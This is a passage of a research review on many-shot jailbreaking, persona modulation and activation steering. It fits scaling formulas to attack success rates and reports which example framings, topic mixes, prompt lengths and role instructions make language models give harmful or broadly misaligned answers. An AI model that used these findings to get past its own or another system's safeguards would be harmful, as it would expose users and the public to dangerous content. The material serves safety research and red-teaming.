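The main test used five sets of personality questions. Three covered the traits just mentioned, and the other two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each set, Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of an answer that matched the persona, using 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths. They averaged over 100 random prompts at each combination, then fitted four parameters (a, b, γ and β) to the resulting 725 averages for each model and question set.

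They then hid the results for two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this until they had hidden every strength once. The correlations between prediction and measurement were high in all three models:

| Model | All probabilities | Crossing points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
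| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

These figures are impressive for four parameters, but the test was easier than it sounds. The held-out data came from new steering strengths and never from longer prompts, so the formula was tested only on numbers of examples already included in the fitting data. For most held-out strengths, the fitting data also included the nearest strengths above and below. The test does not show that someone who had measured up to 16 examples could have forecast a crossing point at 100.

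A high correlation also doesn't show that the predictions were accurate, since predictions that were all ten points too low would still correlate perfectly with the results. Many of the measurements lie on the plateau near 100%, where any S-shaped curve in roughly the right place would fit well. Steering had spread the crossing points out along the axis, so their high correlations mostly confirm that the formula captures the effect of steering.

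The formula remained accurate in some less familiar cases. The correlation was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, and 0.96 for a task without a persona, in which the examples swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news. It fell to 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

All these models date from 2024. The nearest evidence for models in use in 2026 comes from *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), which assumed that the log-odds rise linearly with the number of examples (β = 1) and predicted held-out success rates with a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. The paper's own rates suggest that later examples add less than earlier ones. On text prompts, GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers 11% of the time without examples,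 29% with 4, 36% with 8 and 47% with 12. The first four examples added 1.2 to the log-odds and the next eight added only 0.8, roughly what a β of 0.4 would give. The examples contained adversarial alterations, so plain ones would probably have had less effect.

### How firmly the data fix the parameters

A formula can fit a curve well and still leave its parameters uncertain. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) applied the log-odds formula to a different task, in which Llama 3.1 8B read random walks through a hidden network of words and had to predict a valid next word. In one fit, the baseline part of the starting bias reached −15, the lowest value their search allowed. They note that the search would otherwise have gone lower, and that this may have distorted another estimate.

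The illustrative curve had b = −4, γ = 1 and β = 0.5. A curve with b = −8, γ = 4 and β = 0.25 also crosses at 16 examples. It gives the persona a probability of 9% at 4 examples, compared with 12% for the first curve, and 86% at 36 examples, compared with 88%. The two would be hard to tell apart with a few hundred sampled replies at each number of examples. But without examples, the first curve gives a probability of 1.8% and the second 0.03%. Measurements around the crossing point can therefore give a good estimate of the crossing point but a poor one of the starting bias. Bigelow and colleagues reduced this problem by including prompts without examples.

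The uncertainty matters more when the crossing point lies beyond the tested doses, because the formula raises −b/γ to the power 1/β. If b = −4 and γ = 0.4, the crossing point is 167 examples when β is 0.45, 100 when β is 0.5, and 66 when β is 0.55. Forecasts from short prompts should therefore give a range.

### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora and colleagues also start from competing behaviours, but they don't assume that a model which has settled on one of them will always give the matching answer. With two behaviours, their law for the probability of the demonstrated answer after n examples is

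P(n) = [ρ₁·P₁^(κn+1) + ρ₀·P₀^(κn+1)] / [ρ₁·P₁^(κn) + ρ₀·P₀^(κn)]

P₁ is the probability of that answer under the behaviour that the examples demonstrate, and P₀ is its probability under the alternative. The prior probabilities of the two behaviours are ρ₁ and ρ₀. The last constant, κ, sets how much evidence one example provides, since a long and informative example may count for more than a short one. (The original has K for κ, but K already stands for the floor of the power law.)

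The law looks more forbidding than it is. Rearranged, it becomes

P(n) = P₀ + (P₁ − P₀)·w(n)

where w(n) is the probability that the demonstrated behaviour is the right one, and its log-odds are

log(ρ₁/ρ₀) + κ·n·log(P₁/P₀)

This is a logistic curve with β fixed at 1, a floor of P₀ and a ceiling of P₁. If P₀ is 2%, P₁ is 90%, the prior on the demonstrated behaviour is one in a thousand and κ is 0.1, the answer has a probability of about 5% after 9 examples, 45% after 18 and 87% after 27.

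The ceiling can greatly change a forecast. Under the log-odds formula of Bigelow and colleagues, every persona eventually crosses because the probability always approaches 100%, whereas under the Bayesian law a behaviour with a ceiling of 40% never becomes more likely than not. Claude 2.0 had reached 39% on violent or hateful requests when the test ended, which fits either forecast. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also added a floor and a ceiling to the log-odds formula, which makes it more realistic but leaves two more numbers to estimate.

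The Bayesian law is also limited by its fixed β. Its derivation treats all the examples as identical and gives them equal weight, so the law has no term for evidence whose effect fades.

### Comparing the fits

Arora and colleagues compared their law with the power law, a bounded variant of the power law that has a value at zero examples, and a logistic curve. This logistic curve differs from the one that Bigelow's team later used because it describes the NLL, not the probability, as a function of the logarithm of n. They measured each law's error as the typical distance between curve and data, divided by the average observed probability.

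| Formula | Real models, whole curve | Synthetic data, whole curve | Synthetic data, predicted from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (NLL against log n) | 0.160 | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bayesian | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Power law | 0.168 | 0.027 | 0.062 |

One of the few statistically significant differences on the real models was the logistic curve's small lead over the Bayesian law.

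The averages also hide large differences between tasks. All four formulas had average errors of about 0.05 across the three sets of personality questions, but 0.62 to 0.66 on harmful requests from HarmBench. The error measure divides by the average probability, so the same miss counts for more when the answer stays unlikely. Nearly two thirds of the gap between the power law and the logistic curve comes from Gemma 7B on the HarmBench requests. None of the formulas fits the HarmBench results well, which matters much more for forecasting compliance with harmful requests than the choice between them.

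The synthetic data came from small networks that the team trained from scratch on sequences produced by five known random processes. This data allowed a harder test, in which the team fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and used it to predict the other 95%. The Bayesian law did best, with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

That lead disappeared when the team fitted the first 10% of each curve instead. The power law then had a slightly lower average error than the Bayesian law, 0.042 against 0.044, and the two stayed close as the fitted portion grew. The Bayesian law probably did well on very short stretches because it has few free parameters to overfit. A version with about twice as many parameters, which follows Bayes' theorem more literally, had an error of 0.182 in the same 5% test, the worst of all. The team reports no such test for the real models.

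Bigelow and colleagues report fits only for their own log-odds formula, so there is no direct comparison with rival formulas on the same data. Comparing whole curves might not show which formula is better anyway. *EdgeBench* (2026), which studies how AI agents improve with time on a task, found that several S-shaped curves fitted almost equally well, so the choice between them had to rest on other grounds.

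### Where the curves part

Formulas that agree over the usual range of doses can disagree widely outside it. The following table compares the illustrative log-odds curve (b = −4, γ = 1, β = 0.5) with a power law (C = 6.5, α = 0.81, K = 0) chosen to match it exactly at 4 and 16 examples.

| Examples | Log-odds formula | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | no value |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 12% | 12% |
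| 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 80% |
| 256 | 99.9994% | 93% |

As n shrinks towards zero, the NLL levels off close to −b under the log-odds formula but grows without limit under the power law. At one example, the two curves already differ by a factor of about 30. The easiest way to tell them apart is to measure the model's probabilities with zero, one and two examples in the prompt.

Arora and colleagues see some evidence of flattening, because the three formulas that level off at both ends fitted the real models slightly better than the power law did. They conclude that the curves can't come from the simplified attention mechanism that Anil and colleagues proposed, which levels off only at large doses. The differences in fit were too small and uneven to support such a strong conclusion.

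At large doses, the two formulas can be told apart by how often the model gives the default answer, which is by then the rarer one. After 256 examples, the power law predicts it 7% of the time, and the log-odds formula predicts it about six times in a million. Its probability shrinks like a power of n under the power law but exponentially in n^β under the log-odds formula, which is eventually faster than any power. A few hundred sampled replies would be enough to distinguish the two predictions at 256 examples.

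A positive K in the power law, or a ceiling on the logistic curve, makes this comparison harder. The experimenter must first estimate the plateau and then look at how the remaining distance to it shrinks, which requires measurements at several doses well beyond the crossing point.

Another approach is to measure the slope of the NLL on logarithmic axes between neighbouring doses. A pure power law has the same slope everywhere, 0.81 in the example, while the slope of the log-odds curve rises from about 0.16 at 1 example to 0.4 at 4, 1.4 at 16 and 4 at 64. Earlier researchers had used a power law to describe attacks that repeat an attempt many times. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) applied this check to such attacks and found that the local exponent drifted from 0.1 to above 2 with no sign of settling.

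Averaging over questions can make all of these tests unreliable. If some questions cross at 5 examples and others at 500, each can follow a steep logistic curve while the average rises slowly, much as a power law would. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over randomly chosen questions, so their results don't show whether any single question follows the formula. The same experiment could produce a separate curve for each question.

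## What makes an example count: content, framing and length

The power law and the log-odds formula both treat the number of examples as the dose, but equal numbers of examples can have very different effects. Examples on varied topics carry over to a new topic better than examples on a single topic. The same harmful text can change a model's behaviour or have no effect on it, depending on how the prompt presents it. Adding examples can even weaken the response, which in an experiment from August 2026 was strongest at two to eight examples and then fell.

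### Topic and format

Anil and colleagues tested whether the effect carries over to a new topic by asking Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it examples about other topics. Examples only about discrimination didn't work, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

One plausible explanation is that examples on a single topic fit a narrow rule. If every example is about discrimination, the text could come from an assistant with a blind spot for that subject. A mixture of topics fits better with an assistant that answers anything.

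Deception was a favourable case, however. When the team repeated the test with each of its four categories as the missing topic, success was lower for most of them, though it still rose steadily with the number of examples.

On the insults task, changing the labels that mark who is speaking shifted the intercept of the NLL line but hardly changed its slope, so the exponent stayed nearly the same. The unfamiliar labels seemed to make insults more likely, perhaps because post-training had used the standard ones.

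The model's activations suggest why the slope stayed the same. Anil and colleagues computed the direction that separates the "user" label from the "assistant" label, then replaced both labels with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the activations for the new words lined up with that direction. Once the model represented the new words as speaker labels, each further example could have its usual effect.

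### Share, redundancy and strength

Zhang and colleagues extended the log-odds approach to examples of unequal weight. They assume that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and that the log-odds of the harmful mode are

L = L₀ + Σhᵢ − Σsⱼ − Σrᵢⱼ

L₀ is the starting value. Each harmful example adds an amount hᵢ, and each harmless one subtracts an amount sⱼ. The last term subtracts rᵢⱼ for every pair of harmful examples, with a larger amount for pairs that resemble each other. (The original uses α, β and γ, which already stand for other quantities.)

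They tested the formula by changing one property of the prompt at a time. These are the attack success rates for text prompts with eight examples:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 harmful, 6 harmless | 12% | 17% |
| 4 harmful, 4 harmless | 29% | 30% |
| 6 harmful, 2 harmless | 35% | 36% |
| 8 harmful, on four topics | 36% | 40% |
| 8 harmful, on one topic | 26% | 28% |
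| 8 harmful, on two topics | 31% | 37% |
| 8 harmful, on eight topics | 42% | 44% |

The prompts in the first four rows all have eight examples, so a larger share of harmful examples also means more of them, and these rows don't isolate the effect of share. A fairer comparison uses prompts with four harmful examples and no harmless ones, which gave 29% on GPT-5.4 and 38% on Gemini. Adding four harmless examples made almost no difference on GPT-5.4 and lowered Gemini's rate by about 7 points. Across all seven models in the study, the reduction was between 1 and 8 points. In log-odds, four harmful examples added about 0.9 on Gemini and four harmless ones subtracted about 0.3.

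Redundancy had a larger effect. On GPT-5.4, eight examples added 1.1 to the log-odds when they shared one topic and 1.8 when each covered a different topic. On both of these commercial models, eight examples on one topic had less effect than four on four topics, but this was not true of the smallest open models.

These figures may overstate the value of variety itself, because a prompt that covers more topics is more likely to include the topic of the final question. The test by Anil and colleagues avoids this problem by leaving that topic out of the examples. Kim and colleagues, who tested open models from 2024, found no consistent advantage for mixed topics. They suspect the results differ because they took their examples from public collections, while Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones. The choice of topic still made a large difference in some of their results. With prompts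 of about 125,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers 43% of the time after examples of discrimination and 100% of the time after examples of crime. But the most effective topic varied between models.

Zhang and colleagues use "strength" to mean the size of the adversarial alterations to the examples, not how harmful or persuasive their content is. Making the alterations eight times as large raised GPT-5.4's rate from 35% to 52%. The final questions contained the same kind of alterations, so the results provide little evidence about what makes an ordinary example strong.

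The redundancy term implies that adding examples can eventually make a harmful answer less likely. Suppose that every example adds h to the log-odds of a harmful answer and every pair subtracts r. The nth example forms a pair with each of the n − 1 before it, so it changes the log-odds by h − r(n − 1). If h is 0.4 and r is 0.02, every example after the 21st lowers them. That seems wrong, since an example that only repeats earlier ones should add nothing. Zhang and colleagues did not test this version. They used at most 12 examples and made their predictions with a simpler formula that leaves out the pairs. Still, at least one measured curve does fall as the number of examples grows.

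### Behaviour to continue or documents to consult

Harmful text in a prompt can be presented as something the assistant said earlier or as something for it to read. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two. Each prompt contained eight pieces of reckless advice about either investments or extreme sports. In one version, each piece was the assistant's answer to a user, and the prompt ended with a new question for the assistant. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as document excerpts to consult, without the users' questions.

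The 64 final questions covered subjects such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing. Most had nothing to do with investments or sports, so the model was less likely to be merely continuing a pattern of answers, as it might have been in the personality tests. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies. The outcome measured was broad misalignment, the share of replies that were coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

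On Gemini 3.1 Pro, broad misalignment was 30.6% when the investment advice appeared as the assistant's own answers and 0.6% when it appeared as documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. For example, when a user asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home if it had seen the advice as its own answers. If it had seen the advice as documents, it suggested learning a few phrases of the local language.

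The gap of 30 to 32 points is an average over ten separate sets of eight examples for each subject. Every set produced a gap, but it ranged from 11 to 44 points, so the choice of examples matters even within one subject. The gap also remained when the team left out every question related to money, physical risk, health or crime. On the other 35 questions, the rates after the assistant's own answers were 29% for investments and 31% for sports.

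The two versions differ in layout as well as in purpose, so Liu and colleagues tried intermediate forms with the investment advice. A question-and-answer layout had almost no effect if the prompt described the answers as bad examples or as other people's cases. A log of the assistant's past answers, with no request to continue, gave 4%. Adding an instruction to continue in the same manner raised the rate to 52% for the log and from 0% to 68% for documents. The original examples gave 38% in the same test.

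The instruction does nothing without harmful content to follow. For the next test, the team wrote safe documents that matched the harmful ones in length to within two words. The rates are for the 35 unrelated questions:

| Documents | Instruction to continue | Investments | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | No | 0% | 0% |
| Safe | Yes | 0% | 0% |

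Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary obedience would produce the same table, since a model told to imitate reckless advice will give reckless advice. The result is more informative about plain examples, which contain no such instruction. They seem to work because a series of the assistant's own answers, followed by an empty space for the next one, already prompts the model to continue the series.

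The source of the text matters too, at least for some models. Chat systems mark each message with a role, such as user, assistant or tool (a search engine, for instance). The team placed the harmful answers either in earlier assistant messages or in messages returned by a tool. Without an instruction to continue, broad misalignment stayed below 5% everywhere. With the instruction, the rates were:

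| Model | Subject | Assistant messages | Tool messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Investments | 52% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sports | 46% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 | Investments | 35% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1 | Sports | 19% | 2% |

Gemini followed the pattern wherever it came from, while Grok mostly did not follow it when it came from a tool. The difference for Grok is large, but it is based on only three sets of examples per subject and narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

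Human raters confirmed the main result. Two people labelled 320 replies from the first experiment without knowing which prompt had produced them, and a third settled the few disagreements. They found broad misalignment in 31% of replies after investment examples, 26% after sports examples and at most 1.3% after documents. The judge's rates were similar or slightly lower.

The judge missed more misaligned replies in the later experiments. Another rater checked 80 replies, confirmed all 14 that the judge had marked as misaligned and found 20 more. Among the Gemini replies that followed an instruction to continue, the rater marked all 11 as misaligned, but the judge had marked only two. The figures in the last table are probably too low, but this sample can't be used to correct them because it deliberately included borderline cases.

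### A curve that falls

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of examples, from 2 to 64, on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Besides the investment advice, they used examples in which the assistant states false beliefs. The figures are broad misalignment among the coherent replies:

| Examples | Investments | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
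| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 48 | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

When the same text appeared as documents, the rate was 0% at every number of examples except one, where it was 1.6%.

Two examples of the investment advice were enough for the full effect. Gemini gave no misaligned replies to the same questions without any context, so the whole rise took place between zero and two examples, the smallest number tested. The rate held steady up to eight examples and then fell by about four fifths. Each figure seems to rest on about 64 replies, so the small rise at 48 examples amounts to only a few replies, but the overall fall, from about 26 misaligned replies to 5, is too large to dismiss. The false-belief curve rises to about 15%, with some scatter and no clear fall.

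Under the power law, the log-odds formula and the Bayesian law with two behaviours, every further example pushes in the same direction, so none of them can describe the investment curve. If fitted to the first few points and extended, any of them would have predicted at least 40% at 64 examples.

The fall came with more refusals, which count as aligned replies. Perhaps the model flags a long run of reckless advice as suspicious, but not two examples. Or more examples on one subject may favour a narrower interpretation, in which the assistant is reckless only about money. If so, its answers about money should have kept getting worse while the others recovered, but the test did not compare the two.

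Liu and colleagues caution that they used a single set of examples for each curve, so the fall could be due to which examples they added or to the length of the prompt, rather than to the number of examples.

In other models, the rate of misaligned replies changed little as examples were added. Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, had a rate of 0% on investments with 8, 64 and 128 examples. Qwen3 32B reached 9.6% on sports with 128 examples and 7.7% when the same advice was presented as documents, so the framing made little difference. The open models mostly refused or became incoherent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misaligned replies in a small test.

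When the curve falls as examples are added, a safety test should cover small numbers of examples as well as large ones. A developer who assumed that more examples are always worse, and so tested Gemini only with the longest prompt, would have recorded 8% and missed the 40% at two examples.

### Examples or tokens

Adding examples also makes a prompt longer, and most experiments can't separate the two. If each example has about ℓ tokens, a prompt of T tokens holds T/ℓ examples, and the power law becomes

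NLL = C·ℓ^α·T^(−α) + K

If examples are similar in length, a power law in the number of examples is also a power law in tokens, with the same exponent and a different intercept. A good fit to the number of examples is then an equally good fit to length. Models also predict ordinary text better as it gets longer, so negative log-likelihood (NLL) might fall somewhat even if the examples had no special effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues saw the NLL of harmful answers fall steadily while the success rate stayed close to zero.

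They separated number from length by filling the same 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. They tested six open models from 2024 on 50 harmful requests. The effect of length is clearest in two of the models:

| Examples | Tokens per example | Total tokens | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | about 64 | about 8,000 | 2% | 68% |
| 128 | about 250 | about 32,000 | 4% | 4% |
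| 128 | about 1,000 | about 128,000 | 92% | 88% |
| 512 | about 250 | about 128,000 | 87% | 85% |
| 2,048 | about 64 | about 128,000 | 64% | 80% |

With 128 examples, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 2%, 4% or 92% of requests, depending on how long the examples were. At the full length, both Qwen and Llama complied with most requests, whether the prompt held 128 examples or 2,048. Kim and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on length and rises sharply near 2¹⁷ (131,072) tokens. Llama's 68% compliance with short examples doesn't fit this conclusion neatly.

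The other four models showed no such jump and never exceeded 14% at the full length. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no jump either. It complied most often (46%) after four examples, and 31% of the time after 512. In the two models that did jump, the rate rose between about 64,000 tokens and the longest prompts tested, which reached the models' 128,000-token limit. Many models perform worse near the end of their context window, so the jump may be a failure at that limit rather than a threshold that any model would reach with enough text.

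These prompts also opened with an instruction to act as an AI without restrictions. The jump still occurred when an ordinary request to be helpful replaced that instruction, with compliance after 512 examples at 92% on Qwen2.5 7B and 78% on Llama 3.1 70B. However, the high rates after only a few examples depended on the role instruction. After two medium-length examples, Llama complied with 49% of the requests under the role instruction and none under the ordinary one.

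Kim and colleagues then replaced the harmful examples with other text. Under the role instruction, 512 examples at the full length gave these rates:

| Examples | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 87% | 85% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 50% | 68% |
| All harmless | 71% | 33% |

Length alone produced much of the effect on Qwen but less than half of it on Llama. In short prompts, harmless text could have a larger effect than harmful text. Llama's rate was 83% after a single harmless example and 47% after a harmful one. Essays and meaningless placeholder text also raised the rate on the Llama 3.1 models. Essays had their greatest effect at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, whereas examples had theirs below about 1,000. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, long stretches of essay text brought the rate below 1%.

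Most of these controls used the role instruction, so they are weak evidence that filler can displace the assistant persona by itself.

Post-training may have weakened the effect of harmful examples. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave more harmful answers after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as expected from in-context learning. In the post-trained version, harmful examples had less effect than in the base version and harmless ones had more. If developers trained the model specifically to resist runs of harmful examples, that training may not have covered harmless text of the same length.

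Length can't explain every difference, though, since Dai and Patel changed how often a model complied just by reordering the same examples.

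## Persona instructions: displacement in one step

In the prompts Kim and colleagues tested, an instruction at the top could matter more than the examples below it. Persona modulation uses no examples, only an instruction to take on a character who would comply with requests the assistant refuses. It can raise the rate of harmful answers about as far as a hundred or more examples can. Researchers have measured this effect on many models, but they know much less about how it grows with the strength of the instruction, partly because it is unclear what "strength" should mean.

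### Naming a character

A many-shot prompt gives examples of behaviour, and the model has to infer what kind of speaker would produce them. Any one example fits several speakers, so the evidence builds up slowly. An instruction names or describes the speaker directly. The model learned how pirates, swindlers and tyrants talk during pre-training, so a few words are enough to specify one. Post-training probably also makes the model more likely to adopt the role, since it rewards following instructions.

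In the log-odds formula, an instruction adds a fixed amount to the starting bias, as steering does. Its strength could therefore also be stated as the number of examples it replaces, and Bigelow and colleagues' steering experiment would work for instructions too.

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* where one sentence was enough. They asked Llama 3 8B whether it often starts arguments, and it replied that as an AI assistant it has no personal interactions. When they added a sentence about ignoring other people's needs to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, the model answered that it loved getting into debates. When they used a kind sentence instead, it said that it tried to avoid conflict. Neither reply mentioned that the speaker is an AI, although the added sentences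 had not addressed that subject. This is one example from a small model, so it doesn't show how often such a change occurs.

### Persona modulation in 2023

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues tested the method on 43 kinds of content that AI companies prohibit (*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, 2023). For each kind, GPT-4 wrote one question, proposed five characters likely to answer it harmfully, and wrote three instructions per character. Each model gave three replies to each instruction, for a total of 1,935 replies per model. For comparison, the team sampled 860 replies without a persona.

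| Model | Harmful replies without a persona | With a persona | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% | 5.8 |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% | 4.7 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% | 5.5 |

All three models date from 2023, so the rates don't describe current models. The baselines also rest on very few harmful replies. GPT-4's 0.23% is two harmful replies out of 860, and one more would have cut the paper's headline figure from a 185-fold increase to about 122-fold.

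Results for Claude 2 allow a rough comparison between persona instructions and many-shot jailbreaking. In tests by Anil and colleagues, 128 examples raised the model's rate of harmful replies to between 29% and 65%, depending on the type of request. One persona instruction raised it to 61%, but that test used different questions and a different judge.

Several of the published questions are harmless. One is a request for lesser-known facts about current events, which GPT-4 in character answered with conspiracy theories. The rates of harmful answers, averaged over the three models, were highest for xenophobia (96%), disinformation campaigns (83%) and sexism (81%). The experiment therefore measured a change in the opinions the model expressed as well as a loss of refusals, so it comes closer to measuring a change of character than most tests of harmful compliance do.

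GPT-4 also judged the replies. Shah and colleagues labelled 300 of them by hand and found that 91% of those the judge had called harmful were harmful, but that it had missed about a third of the harmful ones. If the judge made errors at the same rates across all the replies, GPT-4's true rate of harmful replies with a persona was nearly 60%. The judge looked only for harmful content in the first reply, and the team did not separately check whether the model still identified as an AI.

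### Later models

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 pairs of persona instructions and questions from these data on Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which date from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of answers were harmful with the instructions, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without them. These ranges imply that the instructions raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by at least 3.7.

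Characters chosen for their willingness to comply are an extreme case. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, instead wrote descriptions of about 50 words based on ordinary personality traits, such as low conscientiousness, along with a few darker types. They tested them on about 380 harmful prompts. In a second version, they added five harmless exchanges in which the character behaves in keeping with the description. The figures are attack success rates averaged over the personas:

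| Model | Persona instruction | Instruction and five harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 23.0% |

Llama's rate without any persona was 3.3%, so even these mild descriptions raised it about fivefold. Two 32-billion-parameter models that write out their reasoning before answering gave unsafe answers 15% to 18% of the time under persona instructions.

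The harmless exchanges removed most of the effect on Llama and Gemma but little of it on the Qwen models. These exchanges may show that the character behaves decently, even if it is careless or cold. But Kim and colleagues saw high compliance when harmless examples followed a role instruction, so harmless text does not always restrain a model.

Some models resist persona instructions much better than others. *PersonaHate* (2026) compares how often three commercial models refused to write hateful content, with 3,400 prompts per condition. Persona instructions cut refusals from 96.2% to 29.5% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 100% to 79.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 87.7% on Claude 3 Haiku. Refusals were identified by stock phrases such as "I cannot", so replies that avoided the request in other words would have been missed. The effect may be temporary. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025),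 models with an assigned persona at first followed more harmful requests than models without one, but the gap narrowed as the conversation went on.

### How the Assistant Axis is built

Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis to measure how far an instruction moves a model from its default character, which a harm rate doesn't measure. For each of their 275 roles, they had a language model write five instructions, and they combined each instruction with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. One question is how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomat and a cynic would answer differently.

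The researchers discarded replies in which the model had not taken on the role. They then averaged the activations over all tokens in the remaining replies, at a layer about halfway through the network. The resulting role vector is a list of numbers that represents the model's internal state while it plays that role. They used a separate vector for replies in which the model still called itself an AI. This produced 377 to 463 vectors, depending on the model.

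The team then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. It took 4 directions to account for 70% of the variation in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first direction arranged the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant lay close to one end of this direction but nearer the middle of the next nine.

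The Assistant Axis itself comes from a simpler calculation:

A = d − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m

Here d is the average activation when the model answers the same questions without playing a role, and r₁ to rₘ are the vectors for the fully played roles. A reply's position on the axis is the component of its average activation along A. The axis and the first principal component point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models, whose first component might describe something else.

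Subtracting two averages gives a direction in any model, even one without a distinct assistant persona, so the calculation alone is weak evidence that such a persona exists. The direction's agreement with the first principal component is better evidence, because the team computed that component from the roles alone. The components together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

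*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast between assistant and role-play, but only as a measuring scale, not as the one true assistant direction. In that study, internal features that push a model towards storytelling also moved it towards role-play on the scale. The model may therefore use some of the same machinery to play a character as to narrate one, which would help explain why such a short instruction is enough.

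### Steering along the axis

Steering comes closest to giving a graded curve for personas, because experimenters can increase its strength in small steps. To measure role adoption, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models usually accept these roles while still calling themselves AIs. They gave the model a role, asked it questions such as "Who are you?" and steered it away from the assistant at increasing strengths.

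All three models took on the assigned role's identity more often as the strength rose. Llama did so most readily and described itself as human about as often as nonhuman. Qwen more often described itself as human and invented careers for itself, while Gemma more often described itself as nonhuman. At the highest strengths, Llama and Gemma dropped the assigned role and wrote in mystical, theatrical prose. A single curve for "not the assistant" would therefore combine two different behaviors, playing the assigned role and writing in this style.

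For harmful answers, the team steered models that already had one of the persona instructions in the prompt. Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced the harmful rate, mostly because the models redirected the request to something harmless rather than refusing. Steering away raised it only slightly, perhaps because it was already so high. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* gives figures from a similar test on Qwen 3 32B, averaged over nine languages:

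| Steering | Strength | Harmful assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the assistant | 0.75 | 22.9% |
| None | 0 | 51.1% |
| Away from the assistant | 0.50 | 57.7% |

These rates are far enough from 0% and 100% to compare in log-odds. Each unit of steering strength towards the assistant lowered the log-odds by about 1.7, while each unit away from it raised them by only about 0.5. The log-odds formula predicts equal effects in both directions. The mismatch may come from averaging over languages and requests, or the instruction may already have produced most of the effect that steering away from the assistant could have.

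*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 and found that a trait's expression peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. A steering curve can therefore peak where a standard dose–response curve would level off. The decline after the peak reflects damage to the model's output rather than a return to the assistant persona.

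Li and colleagues found that steering and instructions can rank the same personas in opposite orders of harmfulness, so steering strength can't stand in for the strength of an instruction. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when instructed to be highly conscientious and agreeable, and 81.8% of the time when steered towards the same traits, the highest rate of any persona on that model. At a quarter of the usual strength, steering was less harmful overall than instructions, but the rankings remained reversed, which rules out excessive strength as the explanation. Part of the reason may be that, in this model's activations, the direction for conscientiousness points away from the one for refusal. Unlike an instruction, which works through the meaning of its words, steering adds that direction regardless of what the trait means.

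The pattern differs between models. Steering gave an average rate of 61.8% on Llama, but only 10.8% on Gemma 3 27B and 3.5% on Qwen3.5 27B, where instructions were much more harmful.

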